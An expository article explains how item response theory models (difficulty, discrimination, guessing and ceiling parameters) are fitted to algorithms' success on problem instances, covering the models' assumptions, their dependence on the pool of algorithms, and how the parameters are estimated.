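# Item response theory for evaluating algorithms: difficulty and discrimination as properties of problem instances

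## What item response theory measures, and how it is carried over to algorithms

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing. The models use a single table of right and wrong answers to estimate each examinee's ability and, on the same scale, each question's difficulty. Most also estimate how sharply a question separates able examinees from less able ones. Since the mid-2010s, researchers in artificial intelligence have fitted the same models to tables in which algorithms replace the examinees and problems replace the questions. They want to find out where an algorithm fails as well as how often. It is less clear whether the estimates describe the problems themselves or only how one particular collection of algorithms did on them.

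Item response theory starts from a response matrix, a table with one row per algorithm and one column per problem instance (a single case for the algorithms to solve). Each cell holds 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Here is a made-up matrix with ten algorithms and two instances, X and Y. An extra column shows how many of 100 other instances each algorithm solved, to indicate which algorithms are generally strong.

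| Algorithm | Solved, of 100 others | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 38 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking instances by failure rate puts X and Y level, because 80% of the algorithms fail on each. But X looks like an ordinary hard problem that only the two best algorithms solve, while only the two worst solve Y. The recorded answer for Y may be wrong, so that good algorithms answer correctly but are marked wrong, or Y may be an unusual case in which a crude rule of thumb works. The pattern could also be luck. If two of the ten algorithms solved Y at random, the chance that they would be the two weakest is 1 in 45, so a benchmark with 2,000 such instances would show this pattern about 44 times by chance. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and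 colleagues (2016) make the same criticism of averages in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*. If a tenth of the classifiers get an instance right, the average does not show whether they are the best tenth or an arbitrary one.

### The logistic models

Some vocabulary first. A respondent is whatever does the answering, and an item is whatever it answers. Each respondent has an ability, written θ, which nobody observes directly. Each item has an item characteristic curve, which gives the probability of success at every level of ability. In the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), the curve is

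$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where *b* is the item's difficulty. A respondent whose ability equals *b* succeeds half the time. Raising *b* slides the S-shaped curve to the right without changing its shape, so all items in a 1PL separate respondents equally well.

The two-parameter model (2PL) drops that restriction and gives each item a discrimination, *a*:

$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

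Discrimination (*a*) sets the steepness of the curve, whose slope at θ = *b* is *a*/4. On an item with *b* = 0, two respondents with abilities of 1 and −1 have chances of success of 0.82 and 0.18 if *a* = 1.5, but 0.62 and 0.38 if *a* = 0.5. The difficulty is the same in both cases, but a single answer is much better evidence of which respondent gave it when *a* = 1.5. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) explains that a steeper curve makes it possible to tell two respondents apart by a smaller difference in ability, provided that both are near the item's difficulty.

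Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, warns that discrimination is local, since a curve that is very steep at one point is almost flat far from it. Psychometricians measure this effect with an item's information, its contribution to the precision of an ability estimate, which in the 2PL is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). For a respondent at θ = *b*, an item with *a* = 1.5 supplies 0.56 units of information and an item with *a* = 0.5 only 0.06. Three units above *b*, the flatter item supplies more, 0.037 against 0.024. A highly discriminating item is therefore not always a good one. If every algorithm under test has an ability far above the item's difficulty, all of them will solve it and the results will not distinguish between them.

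The discrimination *a* can also be negative. With *a* = −1.5, the two respondents above swap probabilities, and the weaker one has the 0.82. The 2PL distinguishes X from Y by their discriminations, which are positive for X and negative for Y. The sign also changes how one should read *b*, the point on the ability scale where the curve crosses one half. This point is high for X, between the second- and third-best algorithms, but near the bottom for Y, between the eighth and ninth, even though just as many algorithms fail on Y. The same happens in real fits. In 2016, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues fitted curves to 200 artificial data points, one of which had a difficulty of −2.12 and a discrimination of 6.8, and another a difficulty of −2.11 and a discrimination of −1.7. Both difficulties are very low, but a classifier with θ = 0 is virtually certain to get the first right and has under a 3%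 chance on the second. Sorting instances by *b* is therefore misleading unless one first sets aside those with negative discriminations.

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor, *c*, for respondents who can succeed without any ability:

$$P(\theta)=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

On a multiple-choice question with four options, someone who guesses should be right a quarter of the time, so *c* should be about 0.25. Difficulty is now the ability at which the chance of success is halfway between *c* and 1, here 0.625. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, note that free-response questions do not need *c*.

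For algorithms, whether the floor makes sense depends on the task. A language model facing four options can guess, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) fixes *c* at the chance rate, one half or one quarter, in the first stage of its fit. A random player of a video game will usually score badly, so *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) leaves the floor out. Classification resembles multiple choice, since the algorithm must pick one of a few classes, but on a dataset with three classes, the 2016 fits produced floors of 0.18, 0.71, 0.05 and practically zero for four different instances. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that the parameter only gave the curve extra freedom to bend and was unrelated to the number of classes.

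A fourth parameter, *d*, lowers the ceiling:

$$P(\theta)=c+\frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

With *d* = 0.9, even the most able respondent fails the item one time in ten. *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) gives the usual explanation for school tests, which is inattention or a slip. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, tried the extra parameter on four datasets. It improved the likelihood in only two of them and left the students' ability estimates mostly unchanged, a small benefit for adding a parameter to every item. The parameter may be more useful for language models. When strong models systematically miss an item's reference answer, an IRT model without a ceiling can only fit the pattern with unusual difficulty or discrimination values, whereas a low *d* reveals it, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks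 with Item Response Theory*. A low *d* does not identify the cause, which may be a wrong or ambiguous reference answer or an item too hard for even the best models.

*Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim* (2017) explains how the four models are nested. The four-parameter model becomes the 3PL when *d* is fixed at 1, the 2PL when *c* is also fixed at 0, and the 1PL when all items also have the same *a*.

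### Why testers wanted them

The S-shaped curve is older than the theory. According to Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone was already plotting such curves from schoolchildren's answers in 1925 and saw that their slopes differed from question to question. Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, published one- and two-parameter models in 1952 and coined the term "item characteristic curve". Lord's curves followed the cumulative normal distribution. In the late 1950s the statistician Allan Birnbaum replaced it with the logistic function, which is easier to handle mathematically. (Some versions of the formulas multiply *a* by a constant *D*, usually 1.7, to make the logistic curve nearly match Lord's. Discriminations from a program that includes *D* come out smaller by that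 factor.)

Georg Rasch, a Danish statistician, independently developed an equivalent of the 1PL and published it in 1960. He gave each person a positive number ξ and each question a positive number δ, and set the probability of success at ξ/(ξ + δ). Substituting ξ = *e*^θ and δ = *e*^*b*, then dividing the numerator and denominator by *e*^θ, gives the 1PL formula.

Testers disliked raw scores because they mixed up the examinee with the test. The same student scores lower on a hard paper than on an easy one. The usual statistics for questions have a matching defect, since the share of examinees who answer correctly depends on who sat the test. The item above with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0 shows how the new models avoid this. In a class where everyone has an ability of −1, 18% will get it right, and in a class where everyone has an ability of 1, 82% will, but the item's curve, with its *a* and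 *b*, is the same for both classes. Hambleton and Jones call this property invariance and consider it perhaps the most important difference between the new theory and the old. It holds only where the model fits the data, which requires among other things that a single ability lie behind all the answers. They also say that the new models need more data, in general over 500 examinees, against 200 to 500 for the older statistics.

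Testers then argued for decades about what to do when a question does not fit the model. Rasch's followers wanted every item to have the same discrimination. Benjamin Wright said in a 1992 debate with Ronald Hambleton that "data must fit, else get better data". Hambleton answered that the model should fit the data, and defended separate discriminations. Clauser and colleagues judge that the 1PL has since become the most popular choice in operational testing, mainly because it is easy to use and works with modest samples. In the study of algorithms, a strict follower of Rasch would discard instance Y as a bad item. Other researchers may care about Y more than any other instance, because something has evidently gone wrong there, and will want a model with a parameter that identifies it.

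### Algorithms as examinees

The standard mapping replaces the terms of a school test one by one.

| School test | Study of algorithms |
|---|---|
| Examinee (respondent) | An algorithm: a trained classifier, a theorem prover, a game-playing agent, a language model |
| Question (item) | A problem instance |
| Right or wrong answer | Success or failure on the instance |
| Everyone who sat the test | The pool: all algorithms whose results go into the fit |
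| Ability, θ | The algorithm's estimated position on the hidden scale |
| Difficulty, *b* | The instance's position on that scale |
| Discrimination, *a* | How steeply success changes with ability near *b* |
| Guessing, *c* | How often a very weak algorithm succeeds |

(Some studies invert the mapping, treating the instances as respondents and the algorithms as items.)

The transfer to algorithms began in January 2013, when Hernández-Orallo's *Complexity distribution of agent policies* adapted the response curve to environments in which software agents act. In a September 2014 lecture, he suggested using a set of solvers or algorithms as the population from which to infer difficulty. A preliminary trial on classification followed, with only random forests (ensembles of decision trees) of different sizes as respondents. The 2016 study then widened the pool to 128 classifiers from 15 families.

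An item can be a single data point or a whole problem. In the 2016 study, each item was a data point, such as one of the 270 records in a heart-disease dataset, that a classifier labelled correctly or incorrectly. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used entire video games as items, including the Atari 2600 games on which researchers often test learning agents, and *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity* treats 509 classification datasets as 509 items. The formulas are the same in both cases, but the difficulty values are not interchangeable, because a data point's difficulty is relative to the other cases in its dataset, while a dataset's difficulty is relative to other tasks.

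Results on whole problems are often scores rather than successes and failures, which complicates the modelling. One remedy is a model for continuous scores, such as the linear one Hernández-Orallo describes, in which the expected score is a straight line in θ and the slope measures discrimination. Another is to count any score above a threshold as a success. *When AI Difficulty is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) did this for three of its 18 benchmarks, using the median result for each item as the threshold. Apart from ties, about half the pool then succeeds on every item, so the procedure removes much of the variation in difficulty that the model is supposed to find.

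Pools of algorithms also vary more than populations of students. In the 2022 paper, the pools ranged from 10 systems, for a set of film-review sentences, to 2,310, for a set of outdoor images. Most of the 18 pools had fewer than 500 systems, the number Hambleton and Jones recommend for examinees. Researchers can easily enlarge a pool by changing an algorithm's settings, as the 2016 study did, but versions of one method are hardly independent sources of evidence about an instance.

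### What the models add to averages

The obvious alternative to all this is to take averages of the response matrix. The average of a row is an algorithm's accuracy. One minus the average of a column is the instance's hardness in the sense common in machine learning, the share of the pool that fails it:

$$h_i=1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}u_{ji}$$

where *m* is the number of algorithms and *u*<sub>*ji*</sub> is the entry for algorithm *j* on instance *i*. Instance hardness needs no curve and no assumption about a hidden ability, and it exists even for a pool of nine or ten. A model with more machinery has to earn its place.

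Fitting starts from the same matrix but has to find both sides at once. Birnbaum's method, which the 2016 study used, begins with rough abilities (random numbers, say, or the count of successes), estimates the items' parameters as if those abilities were correct, re-estimates the abilities from the item parameters, and repeats. Given the items' parameters in a 2PL, the most likely ability for an algorithm is the θ that solves

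$$\sum_i a_i u_i=\sum_i a_i P_i(\theta)$$

The left side is the algorithm's count of successes, each weighted by the item's discrimination. The right side is the weighted count expected at ability θ, which always rises with θ. So an algorithm that solves ten items with *a* = 1.5 gets a higher ability estimate than one that solves ten items with *a* = 0.5, although their accuracies are equal. Solving an item with negative discrimination lowers the estimate.

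Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, like the 2016 study, explain ability by saying that respondents who tend to solve the most difficult items receive high values. This is a bit misleading for a 2PL model. When all algorithms face the same instances, a success on a hard instance adds no more to estimated ability than a success on an easy one with the same discrimination. Difficulty matters when algorithms have faced different instances, because solving half of a hard set implies more ability than solving half of an easy set. It also matters in a 3PL model, where the guessing floor reduces the weight of a weak algorithm's success on a hard item because that success was probably luck.

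In a 1PL all the weights are equal, so ability ranks the algorithms exactly as accuracy does. On a complete matrix, 1PL difficulty also ranks instances exactly as instance hardness does, and X and Y receive the same *b*. This weakens part of the usual argument for the models. In their 2022 paper, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues object that average error becomes unstable when the pool contains a system that fails easy instances and solves hard ones, and they recommend item response theory because it gives more weight to systems that behave as expected. A 2PL can do that, but a 1PL counts every system's success equally. Their 1PL fits kept the instances in the same order as average error but put them on a more regular scale, which helps anyone who wants to predict difficulty with a regression. The difficulties within each benchmark had a standard deviation of about 1, while the distribution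 of average error more often had several peaks and outliers.

Most of what the models add on a complete matrix therefore comes from discrimination, which is the harder parameter to estimate. For a column like X, where every respondent above a certain ability succeeds and every respondent below it fails, no finite value of *a* fits best, because the likelihood keeps rising as the curve approaches a vertical step. Fitting programs either stop at some finite value or impose a limit. One of the 2016 instances has a discrimination of 18.7, which is better read as a sign of a very steep curve than as a measurement.

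The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Programs usually fix the scale by giving the pool's abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an ability of 1 means one standard deviation above the pool's average. The direction of the scale is also a convention, because reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination in a 2PL changes no prediction. Analysts choose the direction in which most items have positive discrimination, so a "strong" algorithm is one that does well on most of the instances in the table. If most of the recorded answers in a two-class dataset were wrong, the classifiers with the highest estimated ability would be the ones that agreed with the errors.

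## What the model must assume when the items are problem instances

The logistic curves give every algorithm a probability of success on every instance, but many algorithms are deterministic. A trained decision tree assigns the same label to the same data point every time, so it either always succeeds on that point or always fails. If a fitted model gives the tree a 0.7 probability of success on a point, it is not obvious how to interpret that probability.

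### What the probability means

Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, distinguishes a "stochastic subject" reading of the probability of a correct answer from a random sampling reading. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary test-taker, John, who has a 0.7 chance of answering "2 + 2" correctly. On the stochastic subject reading, John would be right in 70% of repeated tries. On the random sampling reading, 70% of the people with John's level of intelligence are certain to answer correctly and the other 30% are certain to fail, so chance comes only from drawing a person from that group.

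For people, the repeated tries at an item are imaginary, because they would remember the question. In 1959 Paul Lazarsfeld proposed a thought experiment in which someone repeatedly asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations and washes his brain after each answer. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, point out that this story gives the probability something to refer to but is not evidence for any theory.

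One can carry out the brainwashing thought experiment on a program by restarting a randomised search, or a language model that samples its words, from the same state with a new random seed. The stochastic-subject reading fits these reruns, and the fraction of successes estimates the probability directly. A pool of fixed programs fits only the sampling reading, in which a probability of 0.7 means that 70% of programs with this ability solve the instance. Some cases mix the two. Retraining a neural network with a new seed produces a new fixed program, and a response matrix with one run per randomised algorithm reflects both differences between algorithms and luck in each run. Birnbaum's chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* allows for this by defining the probability over persons or over persons and replications.

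If 70% of similar classifiers solve an instance, concluding that a particular one has a 70% chance of solving it requires an assumption that psychometricians call local homogeneity. Borsboom and colleagues stress that this assumption does not follow from the rest of the model and that nobody can test it on people. One can test it on randomised algorithms by rerunning them, but it is false for deterministic ones, because each program's own probability of success is 0 or 1, and a 2PL model with finite parameters never gives either value.

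Determinism also changes what counts as noise. *Zipbench* (2026), a method for shortening language-model benchmarks, uses a deterministic limit of the theory in which each model solves every instance up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, so stronger models solve everything that weaker models solve, and more. A pool of deterministic programs would produce exactly this pattern if the programs differed in only one relevant ability and every instance had a fixed threshold on it. A tester can attribute a student's mistake on an easy question to a lapse of attention, but when a fixed program fails on an easy instance, the cause is some property of the program or the instance that θ and *b* do not capture.

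The sampling reading has its own weakness because it needs a population to sample from. A pool of classifiers usually contains whatever a software library offers or people have uploaded, rather than a random sample of all possible classifiers, so "70% of programs with this ability" refers to a population that no one has defined.

### One ability and rising curves

Unidimensionality is the assumption that one hidden ability accounts for the pattern of successes and failures. Together with two others, that success becomes more likely as ability rises and that nothing except ability links the answers to different items, it has a consequence one can check. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, prove that no two items can then be negatively correlated across the population of respondents. The covariance between items *j* and *k* splits into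 two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j,X_k)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(P_j(\theta),P_k(\theta)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X_j,X_k\mid\theta)\big]$$

The last term is zero if only ability links the answers. The other term cannot be negative, because *P<sub>j</sub>* and *P<sub>k</sub>* both rise with the same θ. Suppose half the algorithms in a pool have an ability of 1 and half have an ability of −1, and two items both have *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0. Each item is solved half the time, so if the items were unrelated, an algorithm would solve both 25% of the time. The model predicts 35%. A clearly negative correlation between two instances therefore shows that at least one assumption has failed, but not which one.

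Suppose two instances depend on different skills. Truong and colleagues derive an approximation in which the correlation between the instances has the same sign as the correlation between the skills. If the algorithms in a pool that are good at one skill tend to be bad at the other, the instances correlate negatively, even though success on each rises with the skill it depends on. A one-dimensional 2PL whose θ mostly follows one skill will then give the instance that depends on the other skill a negative discrimination. In a pool where large systems beat small ones at everything, the same instance will have a positive discrimination. So the sign of *a* can depend on the pool even when the answer key is correct.

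This matters less when one skill dominates. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, accept that the assumption never holds exactly and require only one dominant factor. In their benchmark's proof-writing task, some problems need simple forward inference and others need counting arguments, and they fit separate models to different families of problems. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) offers a reason for optimism about language models, whose shared training objective, predicting internet text, may dominate their performance on many benchmarks. Even if that is right, it gives no reason to expect a single ability behind a pool of decision trees, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour rules.

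Reporting accuracy avoids the assumption if accuracy means just the share of these instances that an algorithm solved, which needs no model. But Truong and colleagues show that using accuracy as a complete summary of ability, as a leaderboard might, assumes a 1PL even if none is fitted. Suppose that an algorithm's total score contains all the information about its ability that its answers provide. Compare an algorithm that solves *j* and fails *k* with one that fails *j* and solves *k*, where all their other answers agree. Their totals are equal, so the two patterns of answers must be equally good evidence for every ability. That requires the odds of success on *j* to be a fixed multiple of the odds on *k* at every θ, which makes the curves parallel and the model a 1PL.

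Researchers often constrain the fit so that success rises with ability. Arkoudas and Batzoglou, for example, estimate the logarithm of *a*, which keeps *a* above zero. This is reasonable if every instance is sound, but it can badly misrepresent an instance like Y in the ten-algorithm example, which only the two weakest algorithms solved. The fitted curve cannot fall, so it becomes nearly flat at a height of 20%. With *a* = 0.1, that requires a difficulty *b* of about 13.9. Unless something else in the fit limits *b*, Y will look like the hardest instance in the benchmark. *JE-IRT* (2025) finds many items with zero or negative discrimination in language-model data, so instances like Y are plausible.

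### Near-duplicates among instances and algorithms

Local independence is the assumption that, once ability is known, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. Near-duplicate instances violate it, and Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, notes that benchmark developers can easily clone an item many times. As Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain, items can be dependent even when a language model answers each one in a fresh session, as is usual. If two items can be solved with the same trick, a model that has the trick will tend to solve both and a model that lacks it will tend to fail both, even when the two models have the same overall ability. In classification, data points that lie close together are dependent in a similar way, because most classifiers treat neighbours alike.

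Near-duplicate instances make an ability estimate look more precise than it is. At θ = *b*, one item with *a* = 1.5 provides 0.56 units of information, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.33. Ten copies appear to provide 5.6 units and reduce the standard error to 0.42, but a fixed program gives the same answer ten times, so the extra copies add no information. A large enough group of near-duplicates can also shift what θ measures towards the trick they share. Those instances will then have high discriminations, while the rest of the benchmark will seem to discriminate badly.

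Yen's *Q*<sub>3</sub> is a common check for local dependence. It subtracts the model's predicted probabilities from the actual results and correlates the differences for each pair of items. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which scores open-ended answers against lists of criteria, recommends this check because several of its items can come from the same answer, but it does not run the check and lists local dependence as a limitation. It also uses language models as judges. Judges that share training data may make the same errors, in which case their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is.

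The rows of the response matrix must also be independent. *Item Response Theory*, a statistical review by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), states as a basic assumption that different respondents' answers are independent. That is plausible for students who do not copy, but much less so for fifty random forests with different numbers of trees. If every algorithm appears ten times in the matrix, the estimates of *a* and *b* barely change, but their standard errors shrink by a factor of about three even though the copies add no information. If only one algorithm has copies, the estimates change as well. For example, suppose 2 of 10 algorithms solve an instance. After adding 20 near-copies of one of those two, 22 of 30 solve it, so the instance appears fairly easy even though most of the original algorithms fail on it.

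Survey statisticians account for the information lost when respondents are correlated by calculating an effective number of respondents. For *m* respondents in equal groups of size *k*, with a correlation of ρ inside each group, this number is *m*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). The 128 classifiers in the 2016 study averaged 8.5 per family, so if the correlation within families were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 27 independent classifiers.

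### What carries over from one pool to another

Even when all the assumptions hold, the unit of the scale is as arbitrary as its zero. Choose any number μ and any positive number *s*, and replace the parameters as follows:

$$\theta'=\frac{\theta-\mu}{s},\qquad b'=\frac{b-\mu}{s},\qquad a'=s\,a$$

Then *a*′(θ′ − *b*′) = *a*(θ − *b*), so every predicted probability stays the same. The usual convention sets the scale's zero and unit from the pool's abilities, so values on the scale are relative to that pool.

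Suppose two laboratories fit a 2PL to the same instances with different pools of algorithms. On the first laboratory's scale, the second pool has a mean ability of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, because its algorithms are stronger and more alike. An instance with *b* = 1 and *a* = 1.5 in the first fit will have *b* = 0 and *a* = 0.75 in the second, although the instance itself has not changed. A pool of similar algorithms produces low discriminations because the unit of ability is small, so one cannot compare raw values of *a* between studies.

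If invariance holds, the two sets of values differ only in their zero point and unit. Plotting the difficulties from the first fit against those from the second should then give a straight line, apart from sampling error. Laboratories that want a common scale need some shared instances or shared algorithms to find that line. As Chen and colleagues explain, a single fit to all the results puts them on a common scale automatically if the sets of instances overlap enough.

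The distances on the scale also depend on the logistic formula. Federiakin considers it a major benefit of item response theory that abilities lie on an interval scale, where equal distances mean equal differences, but concedes that this requires several assumptions. Chen and colleagues note that if one allows curves of any rising shape and any distribution of abilities, one can stretch the ability scale in one place and squeeze it in another without changing the predictions. Such a change preserves the order of abilities but not comparisons of distance, such as "the gap between these two algorithms is twice as large as the gap between those two."

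Where invariance holds, it is an advantage over counting failures. Suppose instance V has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, and instance W has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5. In a weak pool where every ability is −1, 38% solve V and 5% solve W. In a strong pool where every ability is 2, 73% solve V and 95% solve W. Instance hardness ranks W as harder in the weak pool and V as harder in the strong one. The 2PL difficulties, if they could be recovered, would rank W as harder in both pools.

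Even here, the order of difficulty is partly a convention. If difficulty meant the ability needed for a 90% chance of success instead of 50%, V would be the harder instance, because it would need an ability of 4.4 and W only 1.6. This reversal cannot happen in a 1PL model, because its curves never cross.

### Whether difficulty belongs to the instance

For V and W, both pools follow the same curves. Another example is a classification problem with a single feature. The training data contain examples of class A at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and of class B at 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11. The test instances are 7.8, which belongs to B, and 8.1, which belongs to A. Some algorithms make a single cut near 5 and assign everything above it to B, so they get 7.8 right and 8.1 wrong. Others, such as a one-nearest-neighbour rule or a decision tree grown until it fits every training example, follow the lone A at 8, so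 they get 7.8 wrong and 8.1 right.

| Pool | Solve the point at 7.8 | Solve the point at 8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 single-cut rules, 2 memorising rules | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 2 single-cut rules, 8 memorising rules | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The point at 8.1 is the harder instance in the first pool and the easier one in the second, whether measured by instance hardness or a 1PL fit. If the ten algorithms have about the same ability, the fitted difficulties differ by 2.8 units in both pools, but in opposite directions. Only the mixture of algorithms changed between the pools, while the instances and each algorithm's answers stayed the same.

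Suppose two kinds of rule each solve an instance that the other kind fails. A two-parameter logistic (2PL) model might show that something is wrong. If one kind of rule does better on the rest of the benchmark, the instance that only the other kind solves will have a negative discrimination. But which of the two instances looks defective then depends on the rest of the benchmark.

Psychometricians call this differential item functioning: respondents from different groups have different chances on an item even though their abilities are equal. The example Chen and colleagues give is a reading question on a topic that one group knows better. One can model it by adding a term to the curve,

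$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\theta+d+\gamma x)}}$$

where *d* = −*ab*, *x* is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, and γ measures the extra advantage or disadvantage on this item. For the points above, γ is large and has opposite signs. But the analyst has to decide which groups to compare, and some items must be free of the effect. If every instance favoured one family of algorithms equally, the data could not distinguish this from a higher ability in that family.

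Difficulty is therefore invariant between two pools of algorithms if the same curves describe both, which fitting the model does not guarantee. The more the pools differ in how their algorithms work, the less safe this is to assume. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) accept this and make their definition of difficulty depend on the population. They consider a measure of difficulty good if a system drawn at random from a reference population usually does better on the instance rated easier. The measure is anthropocentric if that population is people and AI-centric if it is a representative collection of AI techniques. In *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory*, Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles (2023) likewise calculate the difficulty of datasets from the results of the algorithms they are studying. They see this as an advantage because nobody has to choose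 or compute descriptive features of the datasets.

Difficulty can instead be defined without looking at who succeeds. In 2013, Hernández-Orallo surveyed ways to do this for environments in which a software agent acts and collects rewards. One is to use the Kolmogorov complexity of the problem statement, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This fails for an environment that emits a patternless stream of bits and rewards the agent for copying each one, because the description is long but the winning strategy is trivial. The complexity of the solution, meaning the best sequence of actions, fails on the same example because the sequence is as patternless as the stream. Measures based on the search space, such as how many nearly correct solutions lie far apart, depend heavily on how one represents the solutions.

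Hernández-Orallo therefore turned to policies, the rules by which agents choose actions, and considered defining difficulty as the complexity of the simplest policy that earns the maximum reward. This definition handles the copying task correctly, but it is fragile. In one illustration, the best policy has a complexity of 30, while another with a complexity of 14 does almost as well. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, and it ignores computing time, so the rules of chess can be short while working out a good move is very hard. To get a more robust measure, Hernández-Orallo looked at the rewards of many policies at each level of complexity, including samples drawn with chosen probabilities. These policies are again a population, but an explicit rule defines it, so another researcher could sample from it again.

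The approach does not transfer easily to single data points. The rule "always answer A" solves the point at 8.1, and "always answer B" solves the point at 7.8. Both rules are about as simple as a rule can be, so the two points differ in difficulty only if a rule must also do well on other cases. With that requirement, the point at 8.1 might well be harder whichever algorithms are in the pool, because a rule that gets it right needs an extra interval around 8. But this difficulty depends on the dataset and the language chosen for writing rules, as well as on the point itself.

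### How a program finds the numbers

Ability and item parameters must each be estimated from the other. According to Hernández-Orallo, psychometrics escaped this circularity by starting with informal judgments of people and tasks, which later tests refined. Birnbaum's method does something similar within one response matrix by alternating between estimating abilities and estimating item parameters. Arkoudas and Batzoglou alternate in the same way, but first remove the instances that every algorithm solved or every algorithm failed. They update each instance's *a* and *b* with a step of logistic regression of its column on the current abilities. After each round, they restore the scale's zero and unit and adjust *a* and *b* to match.

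With nothing added, this is joint maximum likelihood, which selects the abilities and item parameters that together make the observed matrix most probable. It treats every ability as a fixed unknown, consistent with the stochastic-subject reading. The unanimous instances have to be removed because, when every algorithm solves an instance, lowering *b* always improves the fit and no finite difficulty is best. *On multidimensional item response theory* (2007) describes the corresponding problem for respondents, where the estimated ability goes to plus or minus infinity.

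A deeper flaw of joint maximum likelihood is that, in a school test with a fixed number of questions, the item estimates do not converge on the true values however many students take it, because each new student adds an unknown ability. The problem fades only when the numbers of students and questions both grow. Chen and colleagues report that, under suitable conditions, the typical error in the item parameters then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller number. In school tests that is usually the number of questions, but in studies of algorithms it is often the number of algorithms. In a study of 24 language models and 400 problems, for example, the smaller number is 24, so adding problems does not help.

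Marginal maximum likelihood, now the standard method in testing, follows the sampling reading. It assumes that abilities come from a distribution, usually normal, and averages over each respondent's possible abilities. A common procedure uses a grid of ability values. It computes the probability of each value for each algorithm from that algorithm's row and the current item curves, refits the curves with those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. Because individual abilities are no longer parameters, new respondents do not add unknowns. But the method assumes the pool is a random sample from a population, and it still has to estimate each instance's *a* and *b* from one short column.

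The discrimination estimate is affected most, because perfectly separated columns like X's push it towards infinity. For example, if four algorithms have known abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, only the two stronger ones might solve an instance. With *b* = 0, the probability of this column is 0.26 if *a* = 1, 0.65 if *a* = 3 and 0.99 if *a* = 10.

In a small pool, perfect separation often arises by luck. If an instance has a true *a* of 1.5 and a true *b* of 0, and ten algorithms have known abilities spread evenly from −1.8 to 1.8, then under the model the column has a 25% chance of being perfectly separated. On a benchmark with 400 such instances, about 100 would have an infinite estimated discrimination. With twenty algorithms spread from −1.9 to 1.9, the chance falls to about 3%, but it is still 22% for instances with a true *a* of 3. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite a recommendation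 of at least 10 to 20 responses per item, from a 1979 book by Benjamin Wright and Mark Stone. Ten responses may be enough for the 1PL, which Wright favoured, but they are far too few for a 2PL.

The errors also spread to the ability estimates. An instance with an estimated *a* of 15 counts as much in those estimates as ten instances with *a* = 1.5. If its curve is steep only by chance, the algorithms that happened to solve it get higher ability estimates. The next round of item estimation uses these abilities, which now match the results on that instance even more closely.

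The usual remedy is a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each parameter value is before any data are seen. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put normal priors on θ, *b* and the logarithm of *a*, and also set limits on *a*. They then look for the most probable set of values, whereas a full Bayesian analysis keeps the whole range of plausible values for each parameter. Both approaches give finite estimates, but for a perfectly separated column the prior largely determines the estimated steepness of the curve. In the four-algorithm example, the same data with a prior on log *a* of mean 0 give a most probable *a* of about 1.3 if the prior's standard deviation is 0.5, 2.2 if it is 1, and 4.9 if it is 2.

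Refitting with different priors is therefore worthwhile before interpreting a high discrimination. *CalibratedRubric* also compares the 2PL with a 1PL instead of assuming separate slopes, and reports intervals from resampled data. If a pool is too small to support separate slopes, the 1PL is the safer choice, although it treats X and Y alike.

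## Experiments with artificial classifiers and deliberately mislabelled data

In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance how good each classifier is or which labels are wrong, so it is hard to tell whether a fitted ability or discrimination has been interpreted correctly. One way to check is to add classifiers of known quality, such as one that is always right, and to put wrong labels in known places. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues did both in a 2016 experiment that later studies of classifiers take as their starting point.

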